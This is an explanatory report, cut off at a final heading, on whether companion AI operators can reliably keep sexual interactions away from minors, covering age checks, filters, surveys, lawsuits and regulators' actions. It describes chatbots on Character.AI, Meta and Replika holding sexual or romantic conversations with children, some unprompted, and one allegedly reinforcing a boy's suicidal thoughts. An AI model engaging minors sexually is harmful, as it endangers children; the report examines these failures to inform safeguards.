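# Can Companion AI Operators Reliably Keep Sexual Interactions Away from Minors?

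## Companion AI, age checks and what "reliably" means

A companion AI is a chatbot that a company designs or markets for friendship, emotional support, romance or role-play. Examples include Character.AI, Chai and Nomi. The user chooses or builds a character, and the software plays that character in conversations that can run for months. Some of these products allow adults to have sexual conversations. The operator, which is the company that runs the product and deals with its users, then has to keep those conversations away from users under 18. It usually cannot see these users, and they may not want to give their real age.

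Companies build general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for tasks like answering questions or drafting text. Some people turn to them for emotional support, but *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) distinguishes them from companion apps, which exist to provide it. Romance is a large part of what companion apps provide. NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions* describes a study of nearly 1,500 popular chatbots, about 63% of which had a romantic or intimate design. One of the researchers thought Character.AI's bots were closer to fan fiction than to a replacement for company.

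The line between companions and general assistants is blurring, partly because users ignore it. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports that people have formed companion-like relationships with general assistants too, though the companies call such use rare. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, surveyed children aged 10 to 17 for its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. Of those who had ever used a companion or an assistant, 54% had done so for "companion-type purposes". That category includes advice about physical health, so it is a poor measure of attachment.

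Companies have also added sexual features to general assistants, or planned to. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) notes that Grok, xAI's general assistant, had a sexual companion character by September 2025. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for verified adults. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) contrasts this plan with the company's promise, weeks earlier, to put teenagers' safety first.

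The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities rather than its marketing. The system must give human-like responses, be able to meet a user's social needs and be able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. The statute exempts bots that do only customer service or productivity work, video-game characters whose replies are limited to the game, and simple voice speakers. A general assistant with memory could well qualify. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, California's definition is slightly broader than the one in New York's earlier law, which also refers to retained user history and unsolicited prompts. The narrower definition, which covers only bots designed or marketed as companions, better suits a question about operators, because a company that sells romance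 has chosen to run this risk. Evidence about general assistants is still relevant where they use the same kind of age check or filter as companion bots.

### What counts as a sexual interaction

Sexual interactions include explicit sexual text, sexual images and sexual talk by voice. They also include romantic or sexual role-play, in which the user and the chatbot act out a relationship or a scene, even if the wording is mild. Advances that the chatbot makes unprompted count too, and a filter that reads only what users write will miss them. Factual answers about sexual health do not count.

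Regulators and companies set different boundaries for sexual content. A rating category in Apple's *App Store Connect Help* covers "a virtual companion that engages a user in sexual or romantic content". eSafety counts high-impact sexual text as pornography. California's duty towards known minors is much narrower. It covers visual material of sexually explicit conduct, and a chatbot "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct". Text-only sexual role-play might fall outside that clause. The same product can therefore pass under one definition but not another.

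### The path of a message

Suppose a 15-year-old installs a companion app on a phone and types a message. The first two controls act before the teenager types it. They belong to the platform, meaning the device, operating system or app store through which a user reaches the product.

The device can supply an age signal. On Apple's phones, *Declared Age Range* lets a parent in a family group choose whether the phone always shares a child's age range with an app that requests it, asks the child each time, or never shares it. According to Apple's *Age Range for Apps & Privacy*, the phone works out the range from the birthdate on the Apple account and the age bands the app asks about, and also tells the app how the user's age was established. The signal's weakness is that its data comes from the user or a guardian, as the marketing news site PPC Land points out. PPC Land adds that the developer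 remains responsible for obeying the law, and reports lawyers' warnings that a signal marking a user as 14 gives the developer actual knowledge of a child's presence, which can trigger legal duties.

App stores can restrict downloads through age ratings and, in some places, age checks. Levytam (2026) reports in *Apple to Require 18+ Ratings for Dating Apps and Romantic Virtual Companions* that Apple is changing its ratings so that romantic virtual companions must be rated 18+, and that every developer has until 12 January 2027 to answer Apple's new age-rating questions. The rating depends on what developers declare about their own apps, and it does little unless the store knows the buyer's age. eSafety found that in the third quarter of 2025, Apple's store applied its age controls only where someone had turned on parental controls.

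That has begun to change in some jurisdictions. Biometric Update's *Apple updates Declared Age Range API for national, state-level age assurance laws* reports that Apple now confirms that users in Australia, Brazil and Singapore are adults before they download 18+ apps. Checks began in Texas in June 2026, according to *Apple begins requiring age verification for App Store use in Texas* (Washenko, 2026). A teenager who opens the companion's website in a browser bypasses the app store and its checks.

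The operator comes next and is the first party that can read the message. It can check age at sign-up and again later. It can also run a content filter, which uses a classifier, a keyword list or a second model to check what the user writes or what the chatbot answers. Chai told eSafety that it passed inappropriate messages to a separate model it had trained to tell users that the messages were inappropriate. The operator also attaches standing instructions about the character's role and limits. If it believes the user is a minor, it can switch to an under-18 mode, a version of the chatbot with tighter limits. Character.AI's version in 2025 had stricter classifiers and a smaller set of characters. The company has since withdrawn chat from under-18s in Australia.

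Many operators then send the message to an API provider, the company that supplies or hosts the language model they build on. The provider can run its own filters on the text going in and coming out. It doesn't deal with users directly, so it can apply an age rule only if the operator passes along the user's age. Splitting responsibility this way can leave gaps. For example, Chai relied on an outside partner to host one of its models and provide the safeguards, but the partner checked inputs and not outputs.

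Training is the control at the level of the model itself. A developer can remove sexual material from the training data, or fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) to decline sexual requests. An operator that uses someone else's model may not know how it was trained. eSafety reports that every model Chub AI used came from community developers who had fine-tuned it and shared it publicly. A separate age check can't work at this level because the model receives only the conversation and the operator's instructions.

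The reply passes back through the provider's output filter and then the operator's, if they have them. This is the first stage at which a sexual advance that the user didn't prompt can be detected. A pornographic website's material can be labelled in advance, but a chatbot composes each reply on the spot. Tech Policy Press argues that this makes pre-screening impossible, so the filter has to judge every reply as it appears.

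If adults are allowed to have sexual conversations, the filter also depends on the age check to determine which rule applies. If the check passes a 15-year-old as an adult, the filter can work as intended and still let sexual material through. This is true of both designs that Tech Policy Press discusses, a separate under-18 product and a single product whose limits vary with age. An operator can avoid relying on age checks by banning sexual content for everyone, but then keeping it from minors depends entirely on the filter and the model's training.

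### Ways to establish an age

With self-declaration, users enter a birthdate or tick a box, and the service accepts the answer. eSafety has called relying on self-declaration alone "flawed and inadequate", yet none of the four companion services it questioned had a robust alternative in the third quarter of 2025.

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age range. An international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), defines the three kinds below.

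Age verification checks a user's age against an authoritative record, such as an identity document. Under the standard, the system must check that the document is genuine, current and unrevoked, and that it belongs to the person presenting it. Verification need not reveal a name or even a birthdate. A digital wallet on a phone can produce a cryptographic proof that its holder is over 18. When users hand over a document or a photograph, the operator or its contractor acquires sensitive data, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers more worrying at small companion firms than at large ones.

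Age estimation software predicts a person's age from a physical feature, usually the face. It compares a photograph with patterns it has learned from faces of known age. The person doesn't need to show a document, but the estimate has a margin of error.

Age inference predicts age from behaviour, account data or conversation. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was building such a system for ChatGPT and might ask for identity documents in some cases. ISO/IEC uses the term differently, classing the analysis of behaviour as age estimation and reserving "inference" for conclusions drawn from verified facts that imply an age indirectly.

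### The two errors

Each of these checks can mistake a minor for an adult (a false acceptance) or an adult for a minor (a false rejection). Operators who estimate age from faces usually set a challenge age above the legal age, such as 25 for an 18+ service. Anyone the software estimates to be 25 or older gets through, and everyone else has to prove their age another way. Raising the challenge age stops more minors but also makes more adults go through the extra check.

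Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) measured both effects for the US standards institute NIST in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*. NIST calls the rate of false acceptance the false positive rate. The figures below, from the August 2025 update, are for a legal age of 18 and one algorithm from Yoti, a firm that OpenAI has used for age checks.

| Challenge age | False acceptances per 1,000 minors | False rejections per 1,000 adults |
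|---|---|---|
| 22 | 48 | 53 |
| 25 | 16 | 92 |
| 28 | 4 | 152 |
| 31 | 1 | 216 |

Raising the mark from 22 to 31 nearly eliminates false acceptances but roughly quadruples false rejections. An operator needs a better algorithm or another kind of check to lower both. Both rates are weighted averages. The false acceptance rate covers minors aged 13 to 17, with less weight on the youngest, and the false rejection rate covers adults aged 18 to 71. A companion app whose adult users are mostly in their early twenties would turn away a larger share of them than the average. The photographs came from immigration offices, with standard lighting and no attempt at disguise, so live selfies could give worse results.

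An adult wrongly rejected at this step is often only delayed, since they can still show a document. Some adults will refuse and leave, which gives operators a commercial reason to keep the threshold low. Content filters involve the same trade-off, because a stricter filter blocks more harmless conversation along with more of what it should stop.

### Three meanings of "reliably"

In the strictest sense, a control is reliable only if no minor ever gets past it, so a single documented failure refutes the claim. The Yoti algorithm still passed about one minor in 1,000 at a challenge age of 31. Filters can't guarantee success either, because replies vary by chance and some users try to break the safeguards. Even a ban for all users falls short. OpenAI prohibited sexual content for everyone in September 2025, and Tech Policy Press notes that its guardrails had at times failed. This is a harsh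 test for an operator, but it may well be what a parent understands by "adults only".

In a second, statistical sense, a control is reliable if it fails at a low, measured rate. That rate means little unless we know what it is a share of. At challenge age 25, the Yoti algorithm accepted 1.0% of 14-year-olds and 6.7% of 17-year-olds, so its overall error rate depends on the mix of ages tested. If children can try again, a rate per attempt also understates the share who eventually pass. For filters, it is natural to measure failures per message, and a heavy user exchanges thousands of messages. Operators may not have these figures. When eSafety asked four of them for the error rates of their safety tools, Chub AI had none, Nomi had stopped recording them, Chai answered "high", "medium" or "low", and Character.AI replied that its monitoring did not translate into such a figure.

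The law mostly uses a third sense of "reliably", which is that the operator takes reasonable steps. A duty of care, for instance, is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to users. This standard concerns the operator's conduct, so a company can meet it even if some minors get through, or breach it before anyone is harmed. What the duty requires depends heavily on what triggers it. California Legislature requires "reasonable measures" for a user whom the operator "knows is a minor", which leaves open how hard an operator must look for minors. eSafety is stricter. If children are likely to use a service, the operator must still take reasonable steps even if its terms restrict the service to adults.

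The evidence on each control has to be judged against all three tests. A face check that wrongly accepts 16 minors in 1,000 fails the first. It might pass the second, depending on what error rate is acceptable. Under the third, a court or regulator could still ask why the operator had not used a stricter check that was available to it.

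## What surveys say about children's use and exposure

In February and March 2026, eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 about the chatbots they use. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. An online panel firm recruited the children through their parents, with quotas for age, gender, location and other traits so that the sample would resemble the population. The sample was not random, though, because only families who had signed up for online surveys could take part.

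Of these children, 78% had used an assistant at some point, 8% had used a companion, and 79% had used at least one of the two. Character.AI was the most common companion, used by 5%. Using a companion did not necessarily break the operator's rules, since Character.AI had an under-18 mode in 2025.

A more relevant figure for age checks is the 2% of children who had used a companion whose own terms restricted it to adults. Six of the companions in the results had such terms: Chai, Chub AI, Muah AI, Nomi, Ourdream.ai and Replika. Australia has about 2.5 million children of this age, so 2% would be around 50,000. Roughly a quarter of the children who had tried any companion had tried one of these six. If "reliably" means that no minor gets in, at least some of the six fail that standard. However, the estimate rests on only about 40 children, and figures for single apps are even less certain.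 eSafety first reported Chai's share as 1%, and Herbert and colleagues later reported it as 2% from the same survey.

The survey put its questions about sexual chat and sexual images only to the 1,047 teenagers aged 13 to 17 who had used an assistant or companion. Of these, 4% (about 42) said a chatbot had chatted or messaged with them about kissing or sex, and 3% (about 31) said one had shared a sexual image or video. Adding those who had received a nude image brings the total to 7%. Separately, 7% said they had used a chatbot to flirt, be romantic or date.

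The "kissing or sex" category is so loose that a teenager could truthfully say yes after explicit role-play or after asking a factual question about contraception. Herbert and colleagues could not tell whether the teenagers had asked for the sexual material or the chatbot had produced it unprompted. Fieldwork ended five days before Australia's new rules on sexual material began to apply to AI services.

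### Why a US survey found seven times as many companion users

Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that studies children's media use, called companion use "mainstream teen behavior" in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). It found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion. It counted 52% as regular users, meaning they used one at least a few times a month. The Australian figure for the same ages was 10%.

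Sampling does not explain the gap. For *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), the research organisation NORC interviewed 1,060 teenagers, 719 from a randomly recruited panel and 341 from an opt-in one, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Timing does not explain it either, because the US survey took place in spring 2025, about nine months before the Australian one, so growth in companion use would have narrowed the gap.

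Most of the difference probably comes from how the surveys defined a companion. Robb and Mann told teenagers that companions were "like digital friends or characters", and that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count. They then asked how often the teenagers interacted with companions. Herbert and colleagues asked children which apps they had used, then classified the apps by how companies marketed them. A 15-year-old who tells ChatGPT about a bad day could count as a companion user in the first survey but would be an assistant user in the second.

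The Australian data allow a rough test of this explanation. More than half of the teenagers who used any chatbot had used one for companion-type purposes, or about 49% of all teenagers surveyed. Counting teenagers by how they use chatbots rather than by which apps they use therefore closes nearly two-thirds of the gap.

Confusion may explain some of the remainder. Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, wondered whether some teenagers had conflated companions with ChatGPT in general (Education Week, 2025). *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) supports that suspicion. It reports on 1,458 US teenagers whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in autumn 2025 through a panel built to represent the country. Only 64% said they used chatbots of any kind, while 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. It's hard to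 see how 72% could have used a companion a few months earlier if only 64% used any chatbot. The 72% is best read as a high estimate of how many teenagers had talked to an AI system, and is weak evidence of how many had installed a companion app.

### Romantic and sexual use in other surveys

Robb and Mann also asked about romance, and the two surveys found similar results. In the US, 8% of all teenagers used or viewed companions as something for romantic or flirtatious interactions. The Australian figure is 7% of chatbot users, or about 6% of all teenagers.

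Other surveys of minors ask related but not identical questions. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* describes a national survey of 3,466 teenagers by the criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and includes a question about unsuitable content of any kind. Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, asked minors about taking sensitive topics to a chatbot, with a sample of more than 1,000 people aged 9 to 17, according to Education Week (2026).

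| Survey | What respondents reported | Share | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues | A chatbot messaged them about kissing or sex | 4% | Chatbot users aged 13–17, Australia |
| Herbert and colleagues | Flirting, romance or dating with a chatbot | 7% | Chatbot users aged 13–17, Australia |
| Robb and Mann | Romantic or flirtatious interactions | 8% | All aged 13–17, US |
| Florida Atlantic University | Using a chatbot for romantic companionship | Over 33% | Chatbot users aged 13–17, US |
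| Common Sense Media | A chatbot said or showed something not OK or not meant for their age | 17% | Chatbot users aged 9–17, US |
| Thorn | Looking for information about sexual health | 18% | Minors aged 9–17, US |

Hinduja and Patchin's result is the outlier. Since 60% of the teenagers they surveyed had used a chatbot, it implies that at least a fifth of all US teenagers had used one for romantic companionship, more than twice Robb and Mann's share. Both surveys aimed to be nationally representative, and chance alone can't explain a difference that large. It probably comes from how each survey asked about motives, but the true figure remains uncertain by a factor of two or three.

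Another widely reported figure cannot show how common romantic AI relationships are among students. WBHM's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* covers a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group. The one in five includes students who have not had such a relationship themselves but know someone who has. If a class of thirty all knew about one student's chatbot partner, that relationship could account for thirty of these answers.

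Thorn's figure is about seeking information, which does not count as a sexual interaction. The 17% in the Common Sense Media survey could include reports of violence, insults or anything else a child found unsuitable. Of the figures here, only the Australian 4% and 3% come from asking minors directly whether a chatbot had engaged in sexual chat or sent them sexual images.

### What children may leave out

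Those two figures are probably too low, because the children were recruited through a parent and many may have had something to hide. Only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion knew about it, compared with 85% for assistants. Fewer than half of the companion users reported any of the personal uses listed in the survey, which is surprising because companions are made mainly for such uses. Herbert and colleagues suggest that children may have been reluctant to disclose their uses and that the list may have been incomplete.

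The Common Sense Media survey also suggests that surveys may undercount exposure. When asked whether a chatbot had ever said or shown something unsuitable, 6% of chatbot users preferred not to answer, a larger share than the 4% who reported sexual chat in Australia. Only a third of those who had seen something unsuitable told a trusted adult about the latest occasion. Surveys can also overcount, since a few joke answers would noticeably raise a figure based on 42 teenagers.

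One study avoids self-report by looking at what children type. Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026), in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, analysed the keystrokes of 3,363 US minors between January and September 2025. Their parents had installed Aura, a paid monitoring app, and the children's devices used its optional keyboard. The researchers grouped each child's typing by app and day, had a language model label the themes, and checked its labels against those of two human coders.

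Explicitly sexual role-play lasting at least two turns occurred on at least one day for 544 of the children, or 16%. These children averaged about 12 such days, counting each app separately, so many of them did more than try it once. Romantic role-play without explicit sex occurred for 15%.

Sexual role-play was more common among the younger children, appearing in 11% to 19% of the daily records of users under 12, depending on age, and in no more than 8% of those of 16- and 17-year-olds. This age pattern calls for caution because parents may monitor a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old for different reasons, older teenagers may be better at avoiding the keyboard, and some devices may have been shared with a sibling or parent. Some stated ages are also probably wrong, since the records list eight users as one year old.

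This 16% comes from keystroke records of what children wrote, while the Australian 4% comes from a survey question about what a chatbot had done. The gap between them therefore does not show that three-quarters of teenagers who have sexual chats conceal them. A chatbot might have refused every request in the keystroke data, although this is unlikely when role-play continues over many days. The labelling was also imperfect, and a single mislabelled day is enough to add a child to the 16%.

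The sample is also not representative. Maheux and colleagues argue that it probably understates the problem, because these children had watchful parents and could switch the keyboard off. But some parents may have bought the monitoring because they were already worried about their child, which would raise the figure. Several of the researchers also work for Aura, which sells the monitoring. Still, the study makes it hard to treat 4% as an upper limit.

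### Assistants reach far more children

In Australia, an estimated 1.9 million children have used an AI assistant and about 200,000 have used an AI companion. Of the children surveyed, 70% had used ChatGPT and about 5% had used Character.AI. Scientific American reports that 59% of US teenagers in a Pew survey said they used ChatGPT.

Romantic use is more common among companion users than assistant users. Among Australian teenagers, 21% of companion users had used one to flirt or date, compared with 5% of assistant users. Herbert and colleagues call the companion figure indicative only, because it is based on so few teenagers. But more teenagers use assistants, so the percentages imply that about 50 in the sample had used an assistant this way and no more than about 25 a companion.

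The keystroke data show a similar overlap. Children commonly used popular companion apps for sexual and romantic role-play and mostly used general assistants as tools, but more than 100 of the 497 children who engaged in romantic role-play did so on ChatGPT. Even perfect age checks at every companion operator would therefore miss a good deal of minors' romantic chat. Explicit sexual role-play may be more concentrated on companion apps, but the surveys don't separate it by product.

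### Which safeguard failed?

When a teenager reports sexual chat with a bot in a survey, the answer doesn't show how it happened. The app may have had no age check, the teenager may have entered a false birthdate, or a face check may have accepted a 16-year-old as an adult. The operator may also have known the user's age, but its content filter missed the message. Each of these problems needs a different remedy. Even for children on adults-only apps, Herbert and colleagues could not say whether they had got around an age check or had never faced one.

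Another problem is the word "ever" in the questions. A 14-year-old who had a sexual conversation with a chatbot in 2025 will still answer yes in 2027, however much the operator has improved its controls since. Asking about the past four weeks would fix that, but only 4% of the Australian children, or about 78 of the 1,950, had used any companion in that period. Spread over a dozen or so apps, those children are far too few to show whether one operator's safeguards work better than another's.

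## Lawsuits, enforcement and company records

Unlike surveys, court cases and regulators' investigations can sometimes show which safeguard failed, because lawyers can obtain chat logs and states can demand company records. An especially large number of these documents concern Character.AI.

### The suit over Sewell Setzer III

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies in 2021 and opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022. Until late 2025 the company relied on the birthdates new users entered, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a consumer-protection suit against the company and its founders. The minimum age in the US was 13, so most teenagers could sign up without lying about their age.

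Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using Character.AI at 14 and died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, brought the first wrongful-death suit against the company. She alleged that chatbots playing characters from a television series had highly sexual exchanges with him, that he came to feel he was in love with one of them, and that this chatbot reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Her complaint reproduced parts of the chats.

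A perfect age check would probably have changed little in Setzer's case, because he was old enough under Character.AI's rules and the company did not yet have a separate model for teenagers. The company banned pornographic content for all users and said its algorithms filtered harmful material, so the failure was more likely in the filter. Some of the romantic talk may have been within the rules, in which case the content policy failed too.

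Character Technologies defended itself partly on free-speech grounds. After a federal judge ruled against it on that point in May 2025, it asked to appeal immediately, arguing that its users have a First Amendment right to receive what a chatbot writes, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). That argument concerns whether a court may hold the company liable for the sexual exchanges, not whether they took place.

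In *Testimony of A.F* (A.F., 2025), a Texas mother told a Senate subcommittee that she had been the second person in the country to file a product liability suit against an AI company, over harm to her son. Another mother, A.R., joined the suit, alleging that her daughter had started using Character.AI at nine and had encountered sexualised conversations there. If so, the birthdate box failed to keep out a child four years below the minimum age, and the filter failed to block sexual material.

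Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. Her parents sued in September 2025, alleging that several chatbots had sexual conversations with her, one of which described violent and abusive acts. The Kentucky Attorney General cites a later *60 Minutes* broadcast, which reported that 10 to 20 chatbots had started sexually explicit chats with her. If the chatbots started these exchanges, a filter that checked only what Juliana typed would have missed their first sexual messages.

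### From a teen model to an end to open-ended chat

In December 2024, days after the Texas suit, Character.AI announced a separate model for users under 18, with tighter limits on romantic and suggestive replies. The company still chose the model by the birthdate a user had entered, so a 13-year-old who had claimed to be 20 got the adult model.

On 29 October 2025 the company went much further, announcing that it would remove open-ended chat for under-18s from 24 November and had begun introducing age assurance in the US. In *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Giella quotes the company calling these "extraordinary steps" and more conservative than those of its peers. Matthew Bergman, who represents several of the families against the company, said that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen another company take responsibility in this way, according to Bloomberg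 Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

For users the operator recognises as minors, removing open-ended chat is a stronger control than filtering it, because there are no free-form replies left to check. But protection then depends almost entirely on the age check. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that children could still reach open-ended chat by giving a false birthdate, and cites researchers for *60 Minutes* who logged in with a false age after the announcement. Kentucky makes part of this claim "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes the claim but has not yet proved it.

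Kentucky also objects to Stories, a feature that remained available to under-18s, in which they choose characters and set up a scenario for them. According to the complaint, some of these stories depicted explicit and romantic relationships. That would be a failure of content policy or filtering, which better age checks would not fix.

The families settled their suits without a trial. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, cites a CNN report of 7 January 2026 on the settlements. Google, which had licensed the company's technology and was a co-defendant in several suits, also settled. The parties did not disclose the sums. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, notes that the court dismissed Garcia's case in October. Kentucky filed its complaint on 8 January, the day after the settlements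 became public, and as of October was the only state whose attorney general had sued the company.

### The bankruptcy and the 2.1 million accounts

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and potential litigation liabilities. Two days later, a coalition of 40 attorneys general notified the court of what they would want from any buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) covers the notice in detail. The states asked for age assurance that relies on more than self-declared birthdates, and for limits on minors' open-ended chats. They complained that the existing limits were voluntary and a buyer could reverse them.

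The notice also contains the account figures that news outlets later reported. In November the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) listed more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them "registered to minors". According to Bot Mutiny, the states took the numbers from Kentucky's complaint, which drew on the company's own records. These showed more than 21.6 million US accounts created by 13 March 2025, including more than 2.1 million with a declared age under 18. The public copy of Kentucky's complaint is redacted where such figures would be expected, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

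The 2.1 million is therefore a count of accounts by declared age, and it is a poor estimate of how many children used the product. One teenager can open several accounts, and some who registered at 17 have since turned 18, but the count also leaves out minors who gave an adult birthdate. The states argue that the lack of adequate age verification from 2022 to 2025 makes it likely that "significant under-18 user data was misclassified as adult data", though they gave no estimate of how much. If one in twenty of the other 19.5 million accounts belonged to a minor, the total would rise to about 3.1 million.

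If the states have quoted the records correctly, users told the company 2.1 million times that they were minors. The company did not need a face scan or identity document to identify those accounts, and it could have applied its strictest rules to all of them from the start. Whether sexual chat reached those users depended on the company's content policy, models and filters.

How often it did so is still unknown. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes what the states' investigations found as "potential" violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. Bot Mutiny lists minors' exposure to sexual content and insufficient age assurance among them. Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) quotes Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, on "kids who were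 pulled into sexual conversations". These allegations carry more weight than an outsider's guess because they come from officials who have investigated the company. But the states have not published a count of such conversations, and no court has tested the claim.

### The sale of the chat records

The chats were among the company's most valuable assets. On 14 November it chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm one day old, as opening bidder for the app and its user data, at $10 million in cash. Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, later turned out to be behind the bidder. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general objected that the buyer could use the data without limit and would not have to honour requests to delete it. The states said the chats included explicit sexual exchanges that characters had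 drawn children and adults into.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of that, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a separate package that includes a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Neither sale is final. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both sales around the end of that month.

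The company denied that the deal was a sale of user data to a data buyer. It said that Smirks and Pangs would keep the app running, that existing users would keep their characters and chat histories, and that the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or associated data.

That last promise depends on the company knowing its users' ages. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult and was missed by the later age checks would presumably be treated as an adult in the transfer, so that user's sexual chats could go to the buyer. The company also did not say in its announcement what will happen to the records it does not transfer. They are probably the best existing evidence of how often a companion had sexual conversations with users identified as minors, though there are obvious privacy reasons to delete them.

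### Replika: minors excluded on paper

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the US company Luka, which runs the companion app Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. It found that the sign-up process asked for a name, an email address and a gender but did not check age, and that the app did not block users even when they said they were minors. It also cited app-store reviews complaining of sexually inappropriate replies, though these are weak evidence of how many children received such replies.

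In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that at the time of the 2023 order the company had not identified a legal basis for using personal data, had given users an inadequate privacy notice, and had no age check at registration or during use. Luka had stated that it excluded minors, and the authority reasoned that a company that says this must take real steps to keep them out. By 2025 Luka had added an age check to Replika, but the authority's technical assessment found it still deficient in several respects.

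The fine covers all of these breaches, so it does not show how large a fine the missing age check alone would have drawn. It was also imposed under data protection law, which did not require the authority to prove that any particular child had a sexual conversation. The case is therefore easier to prove than Garcia's, but it provides less evidence about minors' exposure to sexual conversations.

In February 2023, Luka also switched off erotic role-play for all users. The next month, it restored the earlier version for those who had joined before February, so a minor who had joined in January would have qualified unless some other control stopped them.

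### Meta: rules that allowed romance with children

Meta offers its assistant, Meta AI, in Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, where users can also talk to characters. In May 2025 a coalition of 28 attorneys general demanded answers from Meta after reports that the assistant might expose children to sexually explicit content, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Attorney General Taylor Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Address AI Sex Exploitation* (2025).

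In August, Reuters published details of an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Until then, the problem had looked like a faulty filter. The document set out what behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots, and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it.

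Neither an accurate age check nor a filter built to enforce Meta's rules would have prevented those conversations, because the rules permitted romantic exchanges with users known to be children. The rules did forbid chatbots from describing sexual acts to a child during role-play, so where explicit content got through, a model or filter also failed.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and acknowledged that its enforcement had been inconsistent. It said the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Its explanation that the passages were errors is hard to reconcile with the approvals the document had received, though large organisations sometimes approve long documents that few people have read closely.

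PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures* reports that 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies about the disclosure on 25 August. The recipients included Character Technologies and the companies behind Chai, Nomi and Replika. Later that month Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and would limit which characters teenagers could use. In October it announced parental controls. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until a new version was ready. The suspension would also cover users who claimed to be adults but were flagged as suspected teenagers by Meta's age-prediction system.

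Within five months, Meta went from correcting a written rule to withdrawing the product from minors, much as Character.AI had done, though teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant. Both companies had first tried to make a chatbot that was safe for teenagers. Legal and political pressure probably explains much of the decision to withdraw, but the withdrawals also suggest that neither company was confident its filters would work.

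### Why the cases are hard to generalise from

Lawyers bring the cases in which a child was seriously harmed. The Social Media Victims Law Center represents several of the families, and its complaints rely on the same legal theory. In the firm's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2025*, its founder says that Character.AI "knowingly designed chatbots to mimic human relationships" and manipulate vulnerable children. A parent also has to find the chats, so a teenager who has sexual conversations with a bot, deletes the app and tells nobody will never appear in court records.

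For these reasons, the number of suits cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. A handful of families have sued a company with 2.1 million accounts registered to minors. That is equally consistent with rare failures and with common failures that seldom end in a death or a lawsuit. In the keystroke study by Maheux and colleagues, 16% of monitored children engaged in sexual role-play, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

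Much of the evidence is also hidden from the public. Kentucky's complaint redacts most of the example chats in its section on ineffective filters, so readers cannot tell which came from accounts registered to minors and which from adults' accounts or tests. Chats from accounts registered to minors would show that the under-18 controls failed, while chats from accounts with adult birthdates would point to a failed age check.

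Because the families and Character.AI settled, no court has decided whether the company took reasonable steps. A trial would have been the best chance of an answer, since the company's engineers could have explained what the filter should have blocked and the families' experts could have examined why it had not. The firmest facts in these cases are Meta's admission that its document was genuine and the Garante's finding that Replika had no age check, neither of which required a trial.

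Even those facts describe old products. Setzer and Peralta both died before Character.AI had a separate teen model, and the Garante's main findings concern Replika as it was in February 2023. These facts show that sexual or romantic chat could reach minors when operators barely tried to stop it. Only tests of the stricter controls that came later can show whether those controls work.

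## Benchmark tests of age estimation from faces

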